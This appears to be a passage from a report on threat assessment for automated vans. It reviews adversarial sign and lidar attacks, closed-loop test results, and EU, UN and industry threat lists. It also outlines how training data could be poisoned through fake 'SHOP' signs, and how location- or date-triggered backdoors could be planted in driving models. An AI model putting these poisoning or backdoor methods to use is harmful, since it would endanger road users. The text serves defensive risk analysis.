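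That 71.2% also overstates the pattern's effect. It is an average over the nine distance ranges, and the detector could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

### Redesigning the attack

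The same study also provides some of the best evidence that fooling a component can endanger the vehicle. Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the point where the car must start braking. They also gave more weight to the sizes at which the sign appears most often in a moving camera's images, which are mostly small because a distant sign grows slowly as the car approaches.

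| Attack | Detector | Speed | Car runs the sign, original | Car runs the sign, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | 40 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| Newer patch method | YOLO v3 | 40 km/h | 0% | 40% |
| Newer patch method | YOLO v3 | 48 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| Newer patch method | YOLO v5 | 40 km/h | 0% | 10% |
| Newer patch method | YOLO v5 | 48 km/h | 0% | 80% |
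| Newer patch method | YOLO v5 | 56 km/h | 0% | 100% |

Each rate is based on ten simulated runs. The redesigned attacks work better at higher speeds because the car has to start braking further away, where a small sign is easier to hide. In the earlier simulation by Shen, Wang and colleagues, low speed helped the attacker because that attack worked mainly at close range. So an analyst can't assume that driving slowly always protects the van.

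The zeros in the table also depend on the settings. With the tracker settings of Baidu's Apollo software and gentle braking, the original version of the newer attack made the car run the sign in 20% of runs at 56 km/h. With Autoware.AI's settings, the rate was 50%. Harder braking reduced both rates to 0%, because the car could then register the sign later and still stop.

Objects other than stop signs may be less well protected. In the same study, the simulated vehicle hit a pedestrian wearing an existing T-shirt pattern meant to hide the wearer from detectors in 47% of runs, and a pedestrian wearing a redesigned pattern in 82%. The comparison does not include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of the collisions may be due to weak detectors. Still, the result for stop signs does not apply to every hiding attack.

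### Road signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The attackers did not know the car's recognition model, but their altered speed-limit signs fooled it consistently in real driving. The result covers only one commercial system.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, made by best-selling brands in the United States. They printed patterns from three published methods meant to hide a stop sign or a speed-limit sign from an unknown recognition model. They drove each car past every sign three times on the roof of a car park.

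The attacks failed completely in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, and worked in all three runs of the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, and one used a method whose original paper reported a success rate of only 18.9% on unknown models. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular car is.

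Wang, Xie and colleagues found a possible explanation for the many failures. Three of the cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second, and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could memorise it. To make the car accept a false sign, it has to work only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack works with probability $x$ at each, the chances of success are

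$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and faking one works 97% of the time, even though the component-level rate is the same for both. The formula again assumes independence.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however, because all six patterns failed to hide the stop sign from a car that had no such memory, and the car that the two patterns fooled did have it. The patterns probably also transferred badly to some of the manufacturers' models, which the researchers could not inspect.

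The low test speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. For safety, the researchers drove at 8 km/h, which gives a car about 13 one-second chances to memorise a sign over 30 metres. At 48 km/h it has little more than two. For an attack with $x = 0.8$, the formula gives a success rate of 5% at 8 km/h and about 60% at 48 km/h. A manufacturer that repeats the test should therefore use a closed track and normal driving speeds.

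A newer attack that fakes signs instead of hiding them did much better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested it on commercial systems from two leading car brands. The researchers drove past each false sign ten times and cleared the car's memory between runs. The attack made the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning, with an overall success rate of 97%. This fits the prediction that faking signs is easier than hiding them, although the new attack method may also explain some of the improvement.

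Both studies measured success by what appeared on the car's display. This is closer to the real system than testing a single model on stored images, but it does not establish vehicle-level success.

### Closed-loop tests of 2025 and 2026

In an open-loop test, the model processes recorded images, so its decisions don't affect which images come next. In a closed-loop test they do, because steering and braking change what the vehicle's sensors detect. *AD²* describes open-loop tests as insufficient and compares end-to-end driving systems in closed-loop simulation, with and without an attack.

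*MetAdv* (2025) provides a platform for such tests, with 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. The same attack can run in pure simulation, then with real computer hardware, and finally with a real vehicle connected to the simulation. This makes it easier to tell whether a failure comes from the model, the hardware or the car.

Researchers also ran closed-loop tests of two attacks described earlier: the shifted car in collaborative perception and the lidar attack by Sato and colleagues on a small driverless vehicle. Both tests are better evidence of danger than a detection rate, but neither involved a production car in traffic.

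End-to-end systems may lack the separate tracker that stopped many of the stop-sign attacks. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a patch on four such driving models using recorded driving logs. On one log, the attack counted as successful against all four. The collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of the models and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. These percentages match one to four collisions in 12 scenes, so they may be based on very few cases.

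A random pattern did not change the collision rates, which suggests that the patch's design mattered. But the random pattern counted as a 100% successful attack against one model, so "attack success" in this study does not necessarily mean more collisions. Over a larger set of logs, one model's rate of dangerously short times to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. This result is more useful, although recorded logs cannot fully show how the car and other road users would react to each other.

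*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware. It cites an earlier experiment in which a patch on the road surface made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver could react. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that the driver of a partly automated car may notice an altered sign and take over. Both can be true, because a driver has several seconds to notice an altered sign ahead but much less time to correct a sudden swerve.

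### Which attacks researchers rank highest

Pavlitska and colleagues rated poisoned training images and stickers that hide a vehicle as high risk. They gave the same rating to crafted objects placed in the scene, an attack they consider moderately feasible because the attacker needs physical access. They also rated unfamiliar objects as high risk, since a model can fail on something missing from its training data. They rated delayed outputs as low risk because the problem is internal.

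Pavlitska and colleagues say they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incidents or a panel of experts. The sticker's high rating also depends on the assumption that a missed detection may lead to a crash, which is the point in dispute. This assumption is more reasonable for a van that relies on a single camera than for one that also uses radar to trigger braking.

In *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Grosse and Alahi (2024) analysed attacks across the AI tasks in a vehicle. They assessed exposure and severity but did not carry out a complete TARA, according to Pavlitska and colleagues. Grosse and Alahi see a critical need for more realistic evaluations, and call for more research on training-time attacks, attacks that transfer between models, and whole systems. If poisoning, a training-time attack, needs more study, an analyst should be cautious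 about confidently rating it high or low.

*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) uses DREAD, a method that averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Poisoning the decision model scores 3.8, and spoofing a sensor's identity scores 3.0. Both attacks have the same scores for damage, reproducibility and exploitability. Three quarters of the difference comes from the affected users score, which is 4 for poisoning the model and 1 for spoofing the sensor.

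Poisoning deserves attention under both rankings, but for different reasons. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it easy, while the DREAD table lists it as far-reaching. The second reason is more convincing, because a manufacturer's training data is often hard to access.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose a useful four-level scale for how concrete the evidence is. The first level is theoretical research with no link to driving, and the fourth is a vulnerability already exploited in practice. An analyst could record this level next to each risk rating, so that readers can distinguish a high risk based on a thought experiment from one based on a road test.

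### What changes in the earlier ratings

The table uses the van from the TARA example, which recognises stop signs by camera alone and brakes for any vehicle its lidar reports. The ratings are again illustrative.

| Attack | Earlier risk | Risk after this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a published pattern to hide or change a stop sign | 5 | 5 until the manufacturer tests this van, then 3 if published patterns fail |
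| Covering the stop sign with a bag | 5 | 5 |
| Putting up a false speed-limit sign | not rated | 4 |
| Creating a phantom car with a published lidar method | 3 | 3, or 1 if the lidar's random timing defeats the method |
| Hiding a pedestrian from the lidar | 4 | 4 |

The rating for the published pattern changes most. The original rating assumed that a follower only needs to print the pattern, but most published patterns failed on the commercial cars. If they also fail on this van, the follower has to develop a new one, with as much effort as the first attacker. Two patterns worked every time on one of the cars, so the manufacturer should test the van before claiming the lower risk. The test need not take long, since Wang, Xie and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car for 14 signs with three runs each.

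However, the lower rating would not reduce the risk of the whole threat scenario, because covering the sign is still the easiest attack path. A better tracker would not help against that attack, since it can't track a sign that the camera never captured.

The false speed-limit sign should have its own threat scenario, since the evidence suggests that commercial systems accept false signs more readily than they miss real ones. An attacker needs only a printer and a place to put the sign, so feasibility is high. If a sudden limit of 5 km/h on a fast road caused a rear-end collision with serious injuries, the impact would be major and the risk would be 4. The plausibility check suggested earlier for map and camera limits would also reduce this risk.

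The lidar ratings change less. Randomising the lidar's timing can defeat a published method for creating phantom objects, so an attacker who copies that method again has to do as much work as the first attacker. Random timing does not stop the flooding attack that hides a pedestrian, and the road test provides evidence of that attack's effect on the whole vehicle. The manufacturer could justify a lower rating by showing that the van also brakes when only its camera detects the pedestrian.

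### One junction or a whole fleet

A feasible attack also needs somebody who wants to carry it out. UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute, describes an attack that requires setting up about $10,000 of equipment in view of anyone on the street. It concludes that the risk in daily life is lower than the technical results suggest. The underlying report, *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), lists poor concealment, cost and difficult deployment as reasons an attacker might choose something else.

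This argument is fair for vandals, who can throw a stone from a bridge for nothing. It is weaker for an attacker who wants to stop a particular driverless van and steal its load, or make a crash look like a software fault. Such an attacker may consider $10,000 a reasonable price. We can learn little about these motives from recorded incidents, because the hacks that the NIS Cooperation Group describes mainly exploited conventional computer weaknesses.

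The number of vans an attack can reach matters at least as much as the attacker's motive, and the TARA risk value does not show it directly. A lidar attack needs someone at the roadside and reaches one van at a time. A printed pattern works without the attacker present and can affect every van that passes one junction. A poisoned model reaches the whole fleet, perhaps 10,000 vans in several countries.

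The number of vans a backdoor endangers at once depends on its trigger. If the trigger is a yellow square on a stop sign, the attacker still has to put up a square at each junction, so the number of vans in danger on any day may be no larger than with a printed pattern. However, the trigger works reliably on every van running that model, and the manufacturer cannot remove the danger by cleaning one sign. If the trigger is a common object or a date, or if a malicious update needs no trigger, thousands of vans could fail within the same hour.

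An analyst could therefore record, beside the risk value, how many vehicles share the weakness and how many the attacker could endanger in one day. For a pattern at a junction that 50 vans pass each day, these numbers might be 10,000 and 50. For a malicious update that disables braking, both could be 10,000, which would justify a much larger budget for protecting the update server than for checking road signs.

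## How expert groups compile and share threat landscapes

A manufacturer can test whether a printed pattern fools its own van, but it knows much less about what attackers have tried on competitors' vehicles or what a government might order a supplier to do. Expert groups pool such knowledge in threat landscapes, which are surveys of the threats to a sector, often ranked by likelihood and impact. An analyst using such a ranking needs to know who scored the threats, on what scale, and what they left unpublished.

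The clearest recent example is the assessment of connected and automated vehicles by the NIS Cooperation Group, in which EU member states work with the European Commission and ENISA. The assessment is dated 30 January 2026 and, according to the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), came out on 13 February with a common approach to risky technology suppliers.

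### From 107 risks to 14

The member states first asked national experts from various sectors to name the most relevant risks, which produced a list of 107. The same experts then categorised each risk by impact and likelihood and gave their reasons. Finally, delegates discussed the results in a workshop and in long follow-up talks. These discussions led to the conclusions and recommendations. EU countries had already carried out similar exercises for 5G networks and for telecommunications and electricity.

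Fourteen risks counted as top risks because they had critical impact and medium likelihood, the highest combination that occurred. The expert group does not rank these 14 against each other. The table shows the number of risks in each group, counted from their reference numbers.

| Group | Risks | Top risks | What the top risks involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing and decision-making systems | 9 | 3 | Adversarial techniques, tampering during training, intruders from other systems |
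| Vehicle control systems | 14 | 3 | Radio interfaces, batteries, control units |
| Communication and connectivity | 25 | 1 | Using a communication link to reach other systems |
| Sensing systems | 12 | 2 | Intruders moving into or out of the sensors |
| Charging infrastructure | 8 | 1 | Overcharging the battery |
| Cloud and back-end systems | 19 | 2 | Backdoored open-source libraries, malicious updates |
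| High-risk suppliers | 18 | 2 | State pressure on a vehicle maker or parts supplier |

The groups add up to 105 risks, so two of the 107 are not in any group. The first group, which contains the driving AI, has the largest share of top risks, at three out of nine.

### The entries on AI

In RS_50, an attacker uses adversarial techniques to change how the automated driving system functions. The group's evidence consists of experiments described earlier, including Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, Nassi and colleagues' phantom images, and Sato and colleagues' lidar attack at 60 km/h. Attacks that use a sticker, a hacked billboard or a laser therefore share one score. In the earlier TARA example, the risks from attackers who copied published methods of this kind ranged from 3 to 5, so an engineer can't use the RS_50 score to decide which attack to defend against first.

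In RS_51, a hostile state plants a backdoor during training that makes the system misbehave in particular situations abroad, perhaps at a set time or after a command. If the state makes the vehicle's location part of the trigger, tests in the supplier's own country would not reveal the backdoor. The group considers this risk highly complex to assess.

Some of the 14 top risks overlap. In RS_49, an attacker who is already inside another vehicle system moves on to the decision-making systems. The attacker may have entered through a communication link, which is the risk that RS_56 covers. The same attack path can therefore appear under both entries, and a manufacturer that secures the link also makes RS_49 less likely.

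The experts generally gave sensing risks lower scores. They considered the existing protection adequate if the sensors are isolated from critical systems. They also argued that the harm from spoofing, or feeding a sensor false data, comes from errors in the decision-making systems, so they counted it under those systems. A lidar buyer who reads only the chapter on sensors could easily conclude that spoofing is a minor problem.

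The experts' argument fits some attacks better than others. A sticker exploits an error in the model. But if an attacker floods the lidar so that a pedestrian's points disappear, the detector may interpret the remaining points correctly and still report an empty road. The manufacturer then has to improve the sensor or compare its readings with those of another sensor.

The group believes that type approval addresses RS_50 and RS_49 if manufacturers implement the rules properly, because UN Regulation No. 155 covers manipulated sensor inputs. This seems optimistic, because the regulation's Annex 5 contains little to counter false sensor inputs.

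### Whether anyone has attacked the AI in a vehicle

In January 2026, the group stated that it knew of no recorded attack on onboard AI. It must have meant only malicious attacks, because the same chapter describes how researchers made a Tesla stop for a phantom sign.

Whether there has been a real attack on a driving system through its sensors depends on what counts as an attack. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets to protest against them. The activists did not need to understand the software, but they deliberately gave the vehicles an input that made them stop working, which in TARA terms is a loss of availability. An analyst could reasonably count this as the first such attack. It also supports the earlier point that attackers tend to choose the easiest method.

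The statement still seems to hold in October 2026 for criminal or state attacks that make a vehicle drive dangerously. The newer attacks, such as the sensor tape presented in August, come from researchers. This is weak evidence that no criminals or states have tried, since such an attack would be hard to prove and companies may not publish what they find.

### How far to trust the ranking

Expert judgement is a sensible starting point when there are almost no incidents to count. However, outsiders can't check the group's judgements, because its method is described in an internal document and the published assessment omits the number of experts, the individual scores and the definitions of "critical" and "medium".

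The way the group combines scores could also change the result. Suppose three experts rate a risk's likelihood as low and two rate it as high. The median is low. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the average is 1.8, which rounds to medium. If the risk's impact is critical, it would make the top list when the group uses the average but not when it uses the median.

The experts do not appear to have always kept impact and likelihood separate in the assessment. They gave lower impact scores to risks in which suppliers pass vehicle data to foreign governments, because this collection is already happening. That is a reason to raise the likelihood, but it does not reduce the harm. The group also calls the weaponisation of vehicles by a coerced supplier a "black swan" event, although the top risks on this subject are rated medium likelihood. Without the scale, a reader cannot tell whether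 medium means once in five years or once in a century.

The text also contains plain errors. The chapter on AI labels tampering during training RS_51, but the conclusions label it RS_50. The conclusions therefore list the same number both among the risks that type approval addresses and among the supplier risks that bypass it. The introduction gives EU imports of Chinese cars and other vehicles in 2024 as €781 billion, which is more than the EU's total goods imports from China that year (about €520 billion). The import figure does not affect the risk scores, but it suggests that nobody checked the text very carefully.

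The assessment focuses on suppliers partly because the EU law behind it, the NIS2 Directive, provides for assessments of critical supply chains. Some evidence also supports the concern about suppliers. In 2022, a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled machines stolen in Ukraine. In 2025, the Norwegian public transport company Ruter tested electric buses and found an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop them remotely.

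Both cases show that a manufacturer can reach vehicles after selling them. They are evidence that a state could force a manufacturer to disable a fleet, but they are much weaker evidence for RS_51, because neither involved tampering with a model's training. A state that can already stop every bus with a command has little need for a hidden flaw in the pedestrian detector, unless it wants the result to look like an accident.

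The assessment is not legally binding, but the Commission has announced that it will follow up with concrete measures, and the group recommends restricting high-risk suppliers, especially for decision-making, communication and control systems. Scores on an unpublished scale could therefore influence which companies may sell driving software in Europe. The group might reasonably keep some individual scores secret, since they could reveal where Europe considers itself weak, but publishing the scale's definitions would not reveal this.

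The group asks manufacturers to consider the identified risks, secure their cloud systems and inform customers better about data, but none of its 16 recommendations is to test AI models against adversarial inputs. Restricting suppliers might reduce RS_51, but a European supplier's sign-recognition model can misread a sign with a sticker on it just as easily as a foreign supplier's can.

### Five scenarios from 2021

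The earlier report by Dede and colleagues, published on 11 February 2021, has the opposite strengths. Its six authors worked out five hypothetical attacks in detail instead of collecting a long list of risks. They name eight outside and in-house reviewers, including experts from Germany's federal cybersecurity office and the parts supplier Continental.

The third scenario is about stop signs, and it uses the recordings that vehicles send back to the manufacturer:

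1. The attacker makes a sign in the shape of a stop sign but with the word "SHOP" on it. People ignore it, while automated cars stop to be safe and report an anomaly.
2. A human reviewer at the manufacturer corrects the apparent mistake by teaching the model not to stop at "SHOP".
3. The attacker repeats this with several vehicles, so that the correction is more likely to enter the next version of the model.
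4. After the update, the attacker puts a sticker on a real stop sign to turn the T into an H, and updated cars may drive past it.

Dede and colleagues rate the impact as high and the spread as medium. The whole fleet would have the flaw, but the attacker would still have to alter each sign. The attack is easy to detect if the manufacturer validates the anomalies its cars report, but difficult to detect once the correction is in the model. Recovery takes a lot of effort because the manufacturer may need time to find the faulty update. The affected assets are the decision-making algorithms and the vehicle's functions, and the scenario involves the manufacturer and the road operator.

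Dede and colleagues suggest three countermeasures: hardening the model against adversarial attacks, adding redundant hardware, and making signs authenticate themselves to the vehicle. Redundant hardware probably wouldn't help much, because a second camera would also read "SHOP". Comparing the sign with a digital map would be more useful, since the map should include the real stop sign but not the attacker's fake one. They recommend this comparison in their first scenario but not in this one.

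The scenario is clever because the reviewer is right that "SHOP" is not a stop sign, so a check for incorrect labels would find no problem. The manufacturer would have to ask why the same strange sign had appeared in front of several of its cars, and test the new model on damaged stop signs before releasing it.

The next table compares all five scenarios with the EU list of 2026. The last column is a judgement about which entries come closest.

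| Scenario of 2021 | Impact | Spread | Closest entry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs and lane markings | Medium to high | Low | RS_50, a top risk |
| Intruder in the vehicle manipulates the planner | High | High | RS_49, a top risk |
| Poisoned stop-sign update | High | Medium | RS_51, but only for a hostile state |
| Malicious AI software from the manufacturer's servers | High to crucial | High | RS_82, a top risk |
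| Jamming and satellite spoofing | High to crucial | High | RS_04 for some radio disruption; no top risk for satellite spoofing |

Dede and colleagues also tested two attacks on a sign detector they had trained. In the first, a sticker-like change to a "keep right" sign in a stored image made the detector classify it as "priority road". In the second, an almost invisible change to the whole image made the detector report more than 100 signs where there were two. The second attack needs access to the vehicle's computer, and could make the system respond too slowly or miss real signs.

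The scenarios are a better starting point for a TARA, because an analyst can turn their steps into branches of an attack tree. But they have no likelihood ratings, so a company can't use them to decide which of the five to deal with first. The 2026 EU list includes a ranking but not the steps. An analyst can use both, as long as the company estimates how easy each attack is on its own vehicles.

### One list through the UN system

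UN threat lists can become law, so the negotiations over them matter more to manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the list that became Annex 5 started with a draft table that the carmakers' association OICA submitted on 27 February 2017. A special group on threats met on 8 March with written input from Japan and the United Kingdom, from the Netherlands, and from OICA together with CLEPA, the association of parts suppliers.

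GlobalAutoRegs' *Table of potential cybersecurity threats* (2017) records the next draft, dated 24 March, which added notes on individual threats. In April, the UN's telecommunications agency ITU, the Netherlands and the two industry associations each sent input. The group agreed on a table at its second session on 21 April, less than eight weeks after OICA's draft.

A week later, the Netherlands submitted an explanation of changes to the table, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Rationale for updates made to the cybersecurity threats matrix* (2017). By June, the experts were also discussing what manufacturers should do about the threats. GlobalAutoRegs' *Task Force on Cybersecurity and Software Updates* lists comments from the Netherlands on OICA's proposed mitigations and a reply from ITU to the mitigation principles of OICA and CLEPA.

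The wider task force included China, Russia, the United States and several EU countries, along with ISO, SAE International and the industry associations (Shields, 2017). It made sense to involve carmakers from the beginning because they knew their vehicles best, but a company that will have to defend against every threat on a list has a reason to keep the list short. No AI research organisation took part, which may help explain why Annex 5 has no entry for training data.

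The same group still maintains the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 3 September 2026 the group discussed vehicles built in several stages, approvals for components, and whether one authority must issue both the certificate for a manufacturer's management system and the vehicle approval. The group also invited participants to consider a "general refresh of Annex 5". This is the best opportunity so far to add evasion and poisoning, although the group is still far from agreeing on a text. Under its draft terms of reference, the group would continue until November 2029.

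ITU also developed its own list of threats. Its 2018 draft, *Baseline text of draft Recommendation X.stcv (Security Threats in Connected Vehicles)*, was open only to ITU account holders, and ITU published the finished recommendation in 2020 as X.1371. As is common in international standards work, the public can read the result but cannot easily find out which threats the experts considered and dropped.

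### The UN's AI group

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which oversees the UN's vehicle rules, adopted general advice on AI in June 2024. One recommendation was that AI-related software updates should not significantly change a certified function without a new certification step. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) records that delegates first discussed a resolution but settled on a guidance document because the work was not mature enough.

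WP.29 later set up a separate group for AI. GlobalAutoRegs lists co-chairs from the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States. The group is writing a reference document on how the industry uses AI, what risks AI brings and how companies manage those risks.

The group's papers cover attacks, but only as a small part of their lists of risks. Its April 2026 catalogue had 23 risks, including data poisoning, according to GlobalAutoRegs. OICA and CLEPA proposed a version with 14 risks. The United Kingdom proposed adding six organisational risks, including poor management of AI supply chains.

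The draft for June listed data poisoning under data management, next to distribution shift, where the real world no longer resembles the training data. This grouping makes sense for an engineer who looks after datasets, but it could hide an important difference. Collecting more varied recordings helps against distribution shift, but a poisoner can exploit the extra recordings too.

Evasion attacks were more controversial. GlobalAutoRegs reports that France supported keeping "adversarial input manipulation" in the table of risks, which suggests that someone wanted to remove it. Annex 5 of Regulation No. 155 doesn't cover evasion properly, so without this entry, each group could leave the subject to the other. If the annex did cover it properly, there would be a convincing argument for removal, because the regulation already deals with cybersecurity and two overlapping lists would confuse manufacturers.

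The United States marked parts of the draft as outside the group's mandate and put others in brackets until it had consulted at home. OICA and CLEPA asked for deletions and mergers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*, the group then limited the use cases to driving functions and sent the third revision to WP.29. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that WP.29 extended the mandate by a year, with a formal document due in June 2027, and that the chairs offered support for revising the draft to address its structural shortcomings.

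Even the finished document will not specify which attacks a manufacturer's model must withstand, because it is a reference text and not a regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Revisions on Terms of Reference of IWG on AI* (2026), the European Commission's representative had already questioned in March 2026 whether the group's new terms of reference would meet the needs of a number of countries.

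ISO's committees are working on a more detailed text, ISO 8800, which would be a full standard for AI safety in road vehicles. ISO and the British standards body proposed it at the June session as a common framework to connect general AI standards with the needs of the car industry, and gave 2029 as its date. It would give carmakers one place to look for requirements on training data and robustness. For vans on the road before 2029, the company will have to rely on the existing ISO/PAS 8800 and its own analysis.

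### What companies tell each other

Auto-ISAC deals with more recent and more sensitive information. Carmakers founded it in 2015 so that competitors could warn each other about attacks and vulnerabilities. Members can report a problem anonymously, and Auto-ISAC's analysts pass the information on to the others. It also works with US government agencies, including the road safety regulator NHTSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

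Security teams around the world use the colour labels of the Traffic Light Protocol to control who may receive a report. Red information is only for the individual recipients. Recipients may share amber information with people in their organisation and its clients who need it. Green information may circulate in the wider security community, and information marked "clear" is public.

Suppose a supplier discovers that a certain pattern fools its sign-recognition model in six brands of car. If it shares the finding under an amber label, which limits who can see it, the carmakers can prepare an update before anybody copies the pattern. But people outside the group may hear nothing, including independent researchers and a van maker that uses the same model. The restriction is reasonable while the cars are vulnerable, but much less so once they have the update.

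Auto-ISAC's public Automotive Threat Matrix lists techniques but not how often attackers use them, against whom, or how often they fail. Analysts would need this information to estimate likelihood. The sharing restrictions also make the EU statement about recorded attacks harder to interpret, since a company might know about an attempt that was never publicly recorded.

Dede and colleagues observe that organisations often take security seriously only after an incident or the discovery of a vulnerability, because people tend to believe that bad things happen to others. If so, keeping incident reports confidential withholds the information most likely to change a company's behaviour. Auto-ISAC could publish yearly totals of, for example, attempts to manipulate sensors or training data, without naming the affected companies.

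The NIS Cooperation Group recommends that EU countries consider exchanging information on vehicle incidents through their network of national response teams. It also asks them to share findings with companies. The exchange would improve what governments know, but an outside analyst would benefit only if the sharing with companies also worked.

### National advice and supplier bans

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asks manufacturers in its 2022 cybersecurity guidance to consider GPS spoofing, altered road signs, attacks on lidar and radar, camera blinding, and inputs that cause false detections in machine learning. This list covers more attacks on driving AI than all of Annex 5, but the guidance is voluntary, so manufacturers can sell cars without following it.

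The US Commerce Department took a stricter approach to suppliers in January 2025. Its rule bans passenger cars with automated driving or connectivity software linked to China or Russia from model year 2027, and connectivity hardware with such links from model year 2030. The EU assessment names no hostile country and leaves decisions on restrictions to member states.

A ban based on suppliers' origin is simple to enforce and doesn't require a test that can find hidden backdoors. But it also excludes honest suppliers, and it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an outsider from poisoning a permitted supplier's data. Manufacturers therefore still have to check data and models as described earlier.

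China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Its technical requirements cover external connections, communications, software updates and data, with no separate part on machine learning. Since 2021, China has also restricted how vehicles may handle sensitive data, including data about military areas. The EU assessment raises the same concern about European military sites and recommends rules to keep such data in Europe.

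Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, publishes reports on the security situation in the car industry. It has also worked with the parts supplier ZF on how to audit AI systems in vehicles, which is closer to what an analyst needs than another list of threats. Japan has its own organisation for sharing information among carmakers. Japan has also influenced the international lists by co-chairing the 2017 task force, contributing to the first threat table, and now co-chairing the AI group.

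### Where the lists disagree

The largest disagreement about a single attack concerns satellite spoofing. Dede and colleagues put it in the most serious impact category, while the EU experts grouped it with the lower-scoring sensing risks. The ratings are hard to compare because the first considers only impact and the second also includes likelihood. But experiments by Shen and colleagues support the more serious rating for vehicles that rely on their position to stay in their lane.

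The groups also differ on who would poison a model. In the EU list of top risks, the attacker is a hostile state, and in the 2021 scenario it is someone with a fake sign. The UN's AI catalogue lists poisoning as one of several problems with data. The defences depend on the attacker. Excluding foreign suppliers would not stop the person with the fake sign, and better review of anomalies would not stop a state that controls the supplier, so the van's manufacturer has to account for both attackers.

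The disagreement over suppliers is unlikely to go away, because a UN list needs support from countries that regard each other's companies as a threat. China took part in the 2017 task force and has submitted papers to the AI group, which the United States co-chairs. Such a group can agree on "inadequate management of AI supply-chain risks", the wording of the British proposal, but it will probably not agree on an entry about governments that order their own carmakers to tamper with exported vehicles.
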